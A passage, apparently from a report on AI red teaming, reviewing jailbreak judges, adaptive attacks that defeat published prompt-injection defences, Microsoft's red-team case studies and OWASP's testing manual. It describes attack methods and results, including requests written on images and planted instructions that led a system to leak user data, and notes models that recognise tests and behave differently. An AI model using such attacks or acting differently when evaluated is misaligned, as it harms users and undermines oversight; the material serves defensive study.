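False alarms by the judge also matter more when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts a success if the judge flags any answer. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and the errors are independent, 1,000 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). On one model, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false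 alarms.

Newer judges have not removed the disagreement. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, the success rates from two recently released judges differed by about 30% for two of the target models. Judges are also easy to mislead. When Gao added a refusal sentence before harmful answers that the small general-purpose judges had caught, the judges' verdicts changed in 39% to 88% of cases. The HarmBench classifier's verdict almost never changed, although an attack that used the classifier's parameters fooled it on 21 of 30 answers.

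### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Even a perfect judge would grade only the attacks that the tester sent. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested how much this matters. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with methods that adapted to each defence. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

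The defences were of four kinds. Three changed the model's instructions, for example by marking which text to trust or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three trained the model on examples of attacks. Four were filters for hostile text, including Google's Model Armor. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, relied on something the attacker was not supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task. If the agent takes the same action again, MELON flags the action as caused by planted text.

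Every attack repeated a loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring how well each worked, and using the promising ones to write the next batch. In one version, a language model proposed the texts and the researchers updated its parameters to reward success. In another, a language model rewrote and combined earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries for each scenario. The researchers used gradients against only one defence, because gradient attacks are still unreliable on text. The fourth method was a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

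Nearly all the defences did badly. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported success rate of 2% on a fixed test, and the search raised this to 96%. StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed in 100% of cases.

The next table covers the defences the researchers tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, calendars and messages. "Fixed" is the success rate of one standard attack text, and "search" is the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one text that worked. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed. All figures are percentages.

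| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
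| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

The GPT-5 Mini columns show most clearly how fixed tests can mislead. The standard text never worked on this model, with or without a defence. A developer who added any of these defences could have reported an attack success rate of 0%, but the undefended model had the same score, and the search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios.

Some of the gap between the columns arises because the search could try hundreds of texts and the fixed test only one. But the search often needed few attempts. Against Gemini, it typically found a working text after 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard, and few companies would notice 46 odd emails.

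Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences which change the instructions offer no improvement over the undefended model. That fits the Gemini results better than the GPT-5 Mini results, where Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. There were only 80 scenarios and the search varies considerably between runs, but a drop that large is unlikely to be all noise. Spotlighting may have made the attack harder without reliably stopping it. PIGuard also helped, but it prevented Gemini from completing nearly half the tasks it could otherwise complete.

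People did better than the automated search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them competed against a single run of the search. Among contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

The contest also shows that a low success rate per attempt doesn't mean a defense is secure. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate rounded to 0.0%, yet contestants beat every challenge. Whether anyone gets through matters more to a defender than the average contestant's success rate, because one person can publish the text that worked for everyone else to copy.

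These attackers had unusual advantages. The search could see the agent's output and, for the filters, how confident the filter was. An outsider who emails a company's assistant may see neither. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume a strong attacker, as cryptographers do, because they want to measure the defence rather than how little the attacker knows. Their results for MELON suggest that keeping the defence secret helps, but not much. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any knowledge of the defence, and in 95% once the attacker knew how it worked. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

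The study left out one important group of defences, in which the agent sets its plan of action before it reads any untrusted text. CaMeL, a design from 2025, is an example. Planted text cannot add a step to an existing plan, so the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs limit what an agent can do. For example, it could not read an email and carry out the reasonable requests in it. The study provides strong evidence against training, filtering and better instructions, but because it omitted these designs, it provides hardly any evidence against controls outside the model.

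Even the adaptive attacks could exploit the scoring, so the researchers checked all the attacks by hand. While attacking StruQ, for example, the attacker model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This earned a high score without showing much about the defence.

### Models that recognise the test

A scan can also mislead when the model responds to it differently than it would in ordinary use. The prompts in public scanners are easy to find, so developers can train a model to refuse them. Derczynski and colleagues expected defenders to improve their scores on known attacks without necessarily improving on new ones. GPT-5 Mini's results are consistent with this, though the standard text may have been a weak attack.

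Models may also recognise that a situation is artificial. Test scenarios often contain invented companies and implausible email addresses, and some models write in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Suppose an attack works in 20% of ordinary conversations, but the model recognises 90% of the scanner's prompts as tests and refuses those. The measured success rate would then be 2%. With more prompts, the tester would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

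A judge may also make the opposite error and count a failed attack as a success. Schwinn and colleagues cite research on models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are deliberately useless to the attacker.

Testers can reduce the problem by planting attacks in copies of the company's real documents, rewording the standard prompts and using the live application. If attacks succeed much more often in these more realistic tests, the original scan probably understated the risk. A stable success rate is only mildly reassuring, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

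### What a passed scan is good for

A scan without successes shows only that these prompts, sent this many times to this version of the system, produced no answer that this judge flagged. Scans often send each prompt only a few times. *Weakest Link in the Chain*, a study of reasoning models from June 2025, used garak to run 35 probes on six models and sampled each probe three times. By the calculation used for the triage assistant, three failed attacks in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

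Scans are much better at finding common weaknesses cheaply. In the test by Erez and colleagues, generating the target's answers for a full scan of up to 1,800 prompts cost about $15. Using Grok to grade every category added $5.25. Replacing only the few detectors where Grok helped most raised accuracy from 72% to 82% and cost 15 cents. A company that cannot afford weeks of expert testing can afford a scan, and should check whether old, widely known jailbreaks still work on its chatbot before customers discover them.

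The breadth also helps experts. A specialist in prompt injection may not think to check for invented packages, but garak includes that test. Someone still needs to configure the tools and interpret their results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) proposes having an agent configure them from goals stated in ordinary language, which would save labour but leave open who checks the grading.

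Scans are probably most useful for regression testing, which means repeating the same tests after every change, such as an edit to a chatbot's instructions, to see whether something has got worse. The absolute success rate matters less for this purpose, because a judge that wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers will flag roughly as many each time. A rise from 18% to 30% therefore deserves attention even if neither figure is accurate.

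This fails if the update changes the style of the answers. If the new version apologises before it complies, some judges will record fewer successes even though the model reveals just as much. Someone should read a sample of answers from both runs, including ones the judge passed. As with the triage assistant, the tester needs a record of each run's settings, here including the version of the judge. PyRIT stores every prompt and score in a database, but *AuditKIT* (2026) found no identifier for a whole run in the documentation of version 1.1.0, so testers may have to keep that record themselves.

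## Microsoft's tests of 100 AI products, and whether the two practices should merge

Microsoft built PyRIT because its AI red team could no longer test every product by hand. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products, including bare models, plugins, Copilot assistants and finished applications. In January 2025 it published eight lessons from this work. The team did not report how often each kind of attack succeeded, so the lessons are best read as advice from experienced testers, illustrated with case studies.

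When Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the red team in 2018, he recruited cybersecurity experts, as Microsoft does to probe its other products. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi was leading separate studies in "responsible AI", which deals with harms such as bias and dangerous advice. By the time of the 2025 study, a single team was looking for both security problems and these harms.

### An old video program and a request written on a picture

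The team describes its findings under five headings: the system, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. It takes technique names from ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can. The table applies the headings to two of the team's case studies.

| | Video service | Vision language model |
|---|---|---|
| System | An application that processes videos with generative AI | A model that reads an image and a text and replies in text |
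| Actor | Hostile user | Hostile user |
| Technique | Upload a specially made video file | Write the forbidden request on the image |
| Weakness | An outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video program | Too little safety training on images |
| Impact | Access to internal resources and higher privileges | Content that helps with illegal activity |

The flaw in the video service was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request on the attacker's behalf, often to a machine that outsiders cannot reach. Some video files contain instructions for the program that opens them to fetch material from other addresses, and an attacker could exploit the old version of FFmpeg this way. The service's developers installed a newer version and ran it in an isolated environment without network access. The flaw had nothing to do with the AI model, and a conventional penetration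 tester would have known how to find it, confirm it and test the repair.

The vision model usually refused requests for illegal content when the testers typed them, but often complied when they placed the same kind of request on the image. This involved no unauthorised access, and no update could fix the model as neatly as the new version of FFmpeg fixed the video service. Terms like "usually" and "often" also make it hard to check a repair, because a retrained model might comply half as often and still fit the same description.

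In Microsoft's scheme, the actor can be an ordinary user who means no harm. For example, the team tested how a chatbot responded to someone in distress. Such a test has no attacker, so it is hard to fit into a penetration test, although a bad response could do more serious harm than a leaked file.

Several of the eight lessons follow from cases like these. Testers should start with what the system can do and where people will use it, since the same model is riskier when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with fiction. A model's abilities also affect which attacks are possible. For example, an encoded harmful request can only work on a model that can decode it. The team distinguishes red teaming from running safety benchmarks, because a benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined. It recommends automation to test more widely, but wants people to judge the results,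 particularly when this requires medical knowledge or familiarity with a language and culture. It considers responsible AI harms widespread but difficult to measure, and warns that language models worsen existing security risks and add new ones.

The last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems never ends. The team aims to make attacks cost more than they are worth to the attacker, which is also a realistic goal for most conventional security.

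### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Another lesson is that attackers don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system. Gradient-based attacks such as PGD usually need the model's parameters, which most commercial services keep secret, and can take a lot of computing. Microsoft's testers found that simple methods often worked as well or better. In one operation, they used prompts in a less common language to find a system's internal functions, then planted an instruction that made the system write a script to call those functions. Running the script let them take private user data. They wrote the prompts by hand, and the attack worked because it combined several weaknesses.

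The lesson draws on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, an earlier position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023). They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no real incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples in the researchers' sense. They then obtained data on the commercial phishing-page detector whose attackers cropped, masked and blurred images. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples. Most looked unlike anything in its training data, but the rest included pages whose creators had used tricks that Apruzzese and colleagues describe as decades old.

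This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that criminals use only simple tricks. A page reached the researchers only if the detector was uncertain about it. If an attacker had used gradients to push a page far past the decision boundary, the detector could have classified it as harmless with high confidence, and the page would not have been in the sample. Victims may not recognise such an attack either, and so never report it to a database. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

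Later papers have added less evidence than their number suggests. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect network intrusions, notes that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade one. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this claim rather than reporting a new search.

The economic argument is probably more useful to a tester than the claim about gradients. A real attacker chooses the method that works with the least money and effort, and a defender should prepare for the likeliest attacks first. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team needed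 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker with little time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach.

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 on adversarial machine learning, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Seventy-eight considered only deep learning, although companies often combine it with other methods. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attacks that depend on sending many queries, and few events reach the deep learning layer at the bottom. An attacker has to get past every layer and may not find out immediately whether the attempt worked. A tester who attacks only the neural network could therefore find a real weakness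 that a spammer would struggle to reach.

### What worst-case attacks can measure

Researchers who prefer the strongest possible attacks are usually asking about the model and not about today's criminals. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) defines its measure, adversarial risk, by performance on worst-case inputs. In the notation of the evasion examples, it can be written as

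adversarial risk = average over inputs of the largest L(f(x + δ; θ), y) for any allowed δ

If testers try only a few known tricks, they measure risk over a short list instead of over every allowed δ. A developer can then lower the measured risk by blocking those tricks, without changing the true risk. The paper calls this robustness through obscurity.

This has happened repeatedly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports attacks that got around seven of nine defences accepted at one major machine learning conference. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns against relying only on the Fast Gradient Sign attack, a single-step method that many defences stop almost perfectly. Both papers recommend attacks designed to find flaws that weaker tests miss. *Indicators of Attack Failure* reports the same problem in seven image defences. Schwinn, Scholten and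 colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models risks repeating it.

Simple attacks and gradient attacks also overlap more than the slogan suggests. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), about a defence called Sabre, responds to developers who had called gradient-free attacks out of scope. An attacker who can compute a gradient can always ignore it and look only at the loss, so a defence that claims to withstand white-box attackers must also withstand less informed ones.

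Gradients mainly speed up the search for a weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used GCG, an attack that uses the gradient to choose which positions in a file to change, then tries many replacements and keeps the best. The researchers assume that an attacker without gradients would follow a similar strategy but choose the candidates at random. That attacker would need more attempts to find the same weakness. A gradient attack can therefore help the model's owner find a weakness before anyone finds it by guessing.

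But the worst case is the worst only within the limits the tester sets. Cropping a logo can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, which exceeds the tiny changes that image research commonly allows. Someone testing a phishing detector therefore needs to try both tiny pixel changes and edits such as cropping.

The strongest attack on a language model may not use gradients, since human contestants did best in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Microsoft is right that gradients are often unnecessary, but this doesn't mean a few simple prompts are enough to test a defence, because those contestants adapted their attacks and kept trying. A company should give more weight to easy attacks when deciding what to repair first, but if it claims its defence works, it should let skilled people attack it with any method.

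### Testers from outside the company

In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, saying that no internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist expertise needed to find some failures. One part of the programme funds 18 university labs on six continents. The other is a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's tests in their own fields.

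The university money is an unrestricted gift, and Pistorius (2026), at the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) both report the amount as $25,000. If all 18 labs received the same, the total was $450,000. Because the gifts have no required results, the labs are free to publish findings that Microsoft dislikes. For the same reason, the gifts cannot replace an external test of a product, which would need an agreed scope, access and a report. The second part of EXTRA is closer to such a test, but the announcement does not specify what access the specialists will have or when they may publish.

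### Ninety-nine AI papers and 69 cyber papers

Microsoft tests software and model behaviour together, but the published literature mostly separates them. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming, using data from a review that several of them co-wrote. They sorted the papers by the stages of an engagement. None of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported a pre-engagement stage (where the parties agree on scope and rules), scanning, vulnerability analysis or an attack on ordinary software.

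Part of this gap may come from how people label papers, because a paper that doesn't attack an AI component is unlikely to count as AI red teaming. Publications are also an imperfect guide to practice. Companies seldom publish the results of penetration tests, and an academic who attacks a downloaded model has no client to agree rules with. The two kinds of work do overlap in practice: Microsoft's 2020 exercise in ATLAS combined a stolen account with an attack on a model, and its AI red team found the old copy of FFmpeg. The comparison is still good evidence that researchers in the two fields learn little from each other's publications.

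### The case for a single practice

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Their main argument is that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether it is a model or a web server. Two parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that sometimes follows planted instructions may be harmless in a chat window, and a tool that sends files may be safe when only employees use it. Once the model can use the tool, an outsider may be able to steal the files. Two teams that each test only one part could both report no serious finding.

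The other, practical argument is that AI testers could adopt cybersecurity's procedures and tools with less effort than inventing their own. Cybersecurity has had decades to develop rules of engagement, disclosure procedures and tools such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, two widely used collections of testing software. The field has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.

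Sinha and colleagues are especially critical of unrealistic threat models in AI research. A tester might spend weeks persuading a chatbot to reveal information that anyone could find with a web search. The attack succeeds by the usual measure but may give an attacker nothing new. Disclosure can be careless too. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues suggest better coordination might have prevented this.

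Cyber teams that test AI products may also need other specialists, such as a chemist or virologist to test whether a model gives help with weapons, or a psychologist to test for psychological harm. Testers may also need protection from distressing material, which is rarely a concern in a conventional penetration test.

### The case for separate rules

Opponents of merging the two practices argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software. According to Sinha and colleagues, Shayne Longpre and other researchers want new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager support separate bug bounties with different rules for testers. Julie Peterson, in a post for the AI security company TrojAI, argues that a cybersecurity framework could impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

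Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, take a position between the two. They want AI testers to learn from cybersecurity, but warn that its methods may not transfer well, because AI systems behave probabilistically and depend on their social setting. They also adopt the idea of disclosure centres. A single flaw may affect many models, so a centre would receive reports in a standard form, label them and pass them to everyone concerned. Meta could subscribe to reports about a particular Llama model, and a government agency to reports with consequences for cybersecurity. Testers acting in good faith would get legal protection.

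Much of this proposal comes from cybersecurity, where CERT/CC already coordinates disclosure among vendors and penetration testers already work under rules of engagement. The dispute is therefore partly about who should run these institutions, and less about whether AI testers need them. OpenAI takes the divided approach, with separate reporting channels for jailbreaks. Separate channels make sense for a harmful answer that breaches no one's account, but an attack that uses a jailbreak to steal data could belong in either channel.

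Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities are not different in kind, even if the systems are. This is hard to reconcile with their own description of AI failures as emergent, difficult to explain and often impossible to patch. Their argument about attackers is much stronger. It supports combining both skills in one engagement, since only a joint team is likely to find an attack that crosses from the model into the software. It gives less support to a single reporting system. For example, a virologist should probably assess a chatbot's advice on pathogens before a general vulnerability database publishes it.

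### Failures outside the model

Majumdar and colleagues think a merger of technical teams would be too narrow. In their view, most AI red teaming looks for flaws in a finished model and neglects the surrounding software, the model's users and the organisation that decided to build it. They propose testing the whole system at seven stages of its life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, for example, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do.

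The triage assistant from the security operations centre shows why the setting matters. A test of the model might find that planted text corrupts 5% of its summaries, but whether an intruder escapes detection depends on the analysts. If they read every original alert, they may catch most of the errors. After six months of good summaries, they may have stopped reading the originals. Repeating the test on the unchanged model would still give 5%, but the company would be less safe. Majumdar and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for such changes in people's behaviour as well as the system's.

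Their programme has a drawback that they hardly discuss. A red team that examines a project's purpose, data, suppliers, users and eventual shutdown does much of the work of management, auditors and lawyers, and has no obvious point at which to stop. They offer no trial in which such a team found more than a narrower one, and a client with money for three weeks of testing could not buy all seven stages. It would make more sense for the company to ask the early questions itself before it hires testers, and then give them the answers. For example, a decision that the assistant must never close a ticket is the kind of objective a tester needs.

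### OWASP's eight phases

In October 2026 OWASP published *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), a method that combines much of this and covers models, applications and agents. It follows an earlier guide (OWASP, 2025). The table describes the method's eight phases, with details from NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the draft released for comment in July. The final text may differ in places.

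| Phase | What the testers do | Closest part of a penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set the objectives, the team and the rules of engagement | Planning |
| Reconnaissance | Infer the system's design and defences, for instance from how it refuses requests | Discovery |
| Attack surface mapping | Chart entry points, data flows, trust boundaries and guardrails | Discovery |
| Exploitation | Try prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoning, extraction and attacks hidden in images or audio | Attack |
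| Persistence | See whether the attack survives in an agent's memory or tools, and whether it can reach restricted actions | Attack, from each new position |
| Impact assessment | Establish what data leaked, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is | Attack and reporting |
| Reporting | Give success rates and error rates, with versions for managers, engineers and compliance staff | Reporting |
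| Remediation | Write a detection rule for each confirmed exploit and add the attack to automatic tests | Repair and retest |

The order would be familiar to any penetration tester, and it includes the planning and reconnaissance that Sinha and colleagues found missing from the AI papers. The two practices differ mostly in the evidence testers collect. During reconnaissance, a web server's response may include its version number, whereas testers can only guess a model's family from how it refuses requests, because another developer could have trained a different model to refuse in the same words.

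The two practices differ even more in reporting. A penetration tester often needs to demonstrate a flaw only once, but the draft manual calls for reproducible scores, including pass@k, which usually means the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 5% of the time has a pass@20 of about 64%. Both figures describe the same attack, but a manager might dismiss the first and worry about the second. The report should give the success rate per attempt, k, and the reason for choosing k, such as the number of emails an outsider could send before someone noticed.

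The remediation phase is a sensible addition because it gives defenders detection rules and automatic tests they can use the next day, but these have the same weakness as any fixed test set. Another OWASP project, *AI security testing*, sets out similar steps that end with a retest. For the vision model, the retest should include new requests on new images.

The manual was weeks old at the end of 2026, so there has been little time to show that teams who follow it find more flaws than teams who don't. NeuralTrust has an interest in the manual's success because an appendix features a jailbreak the company developed.

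### What a combined engagement needs

Suppose a company wants a joint test of its triage assistant, which runs on a rented language model, reads web pages and can update tickets.

The team needs someone who can attack networks and web applications, and someone who knows how models fail and can design trials with controls. One person may be able to do both in a small test. The team also needs an experienced security analyst to judge whether a summary is dangerously misleading, because the other testers may not notice a missing detail. If the company's staff work in several languages, the testers should too.

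Permissions are more complicated than in a conventional test because more parties own pieces of the system. The company can authorise attacks on its ticket database but not on the model provider's servers. According to Sinha and colleagues, the usage policies of leading providers often give no protection to researchers who act in good faith, so a tester with the client's written consent could still lose access to the model for sending hostile prompts. The rules of engagement should therefore include the provider's consent, or confine the team to attacks that the provider's terms allow. They should also answer questions that a network test seldom raises:

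- May the testers plant text in live logs, or only in a copy?
- How many queries may they send, and who pays for them?
- Who will freeze the model version, or record any change during the test?
- What happens to dangerous or distressing output, and who may read it?
- How will the team remove planted instructions from the assistant's memory?

Sinha and colleagues divide the duties between the company and the testers. The company defines the scope and the attackers it is worried about, offers the testers legal protection and lets them publish after a grace period. The testers stay within the scope and report what they find through the agreed channel. Both sides should settle in advance who will inform outside parties, because a fix may depend on a software maintainer or model provider that did not hire the testers.

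The report has to connect the two kinds of finding. If planted text makes the assistant request an internal address in 5% of trials, and an old software component then always returns confidential data, an outsider has a 5% chance of stealing data with each attempt. A report on the model alone might list a 5% failure rate with no clear harm, while one on the software alone might rate the flaw as minor because outsiders can't reach the component directly.

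Updating the component closes this route completely, and a tester can confirm that by repeating the attack. The assistant still makes the improper request 5% of the time. The company should record this rate separately, along with the trial conditions and who accepted the remaining risk, because the next tool it connects to the assistant may make the same request dangerous again.
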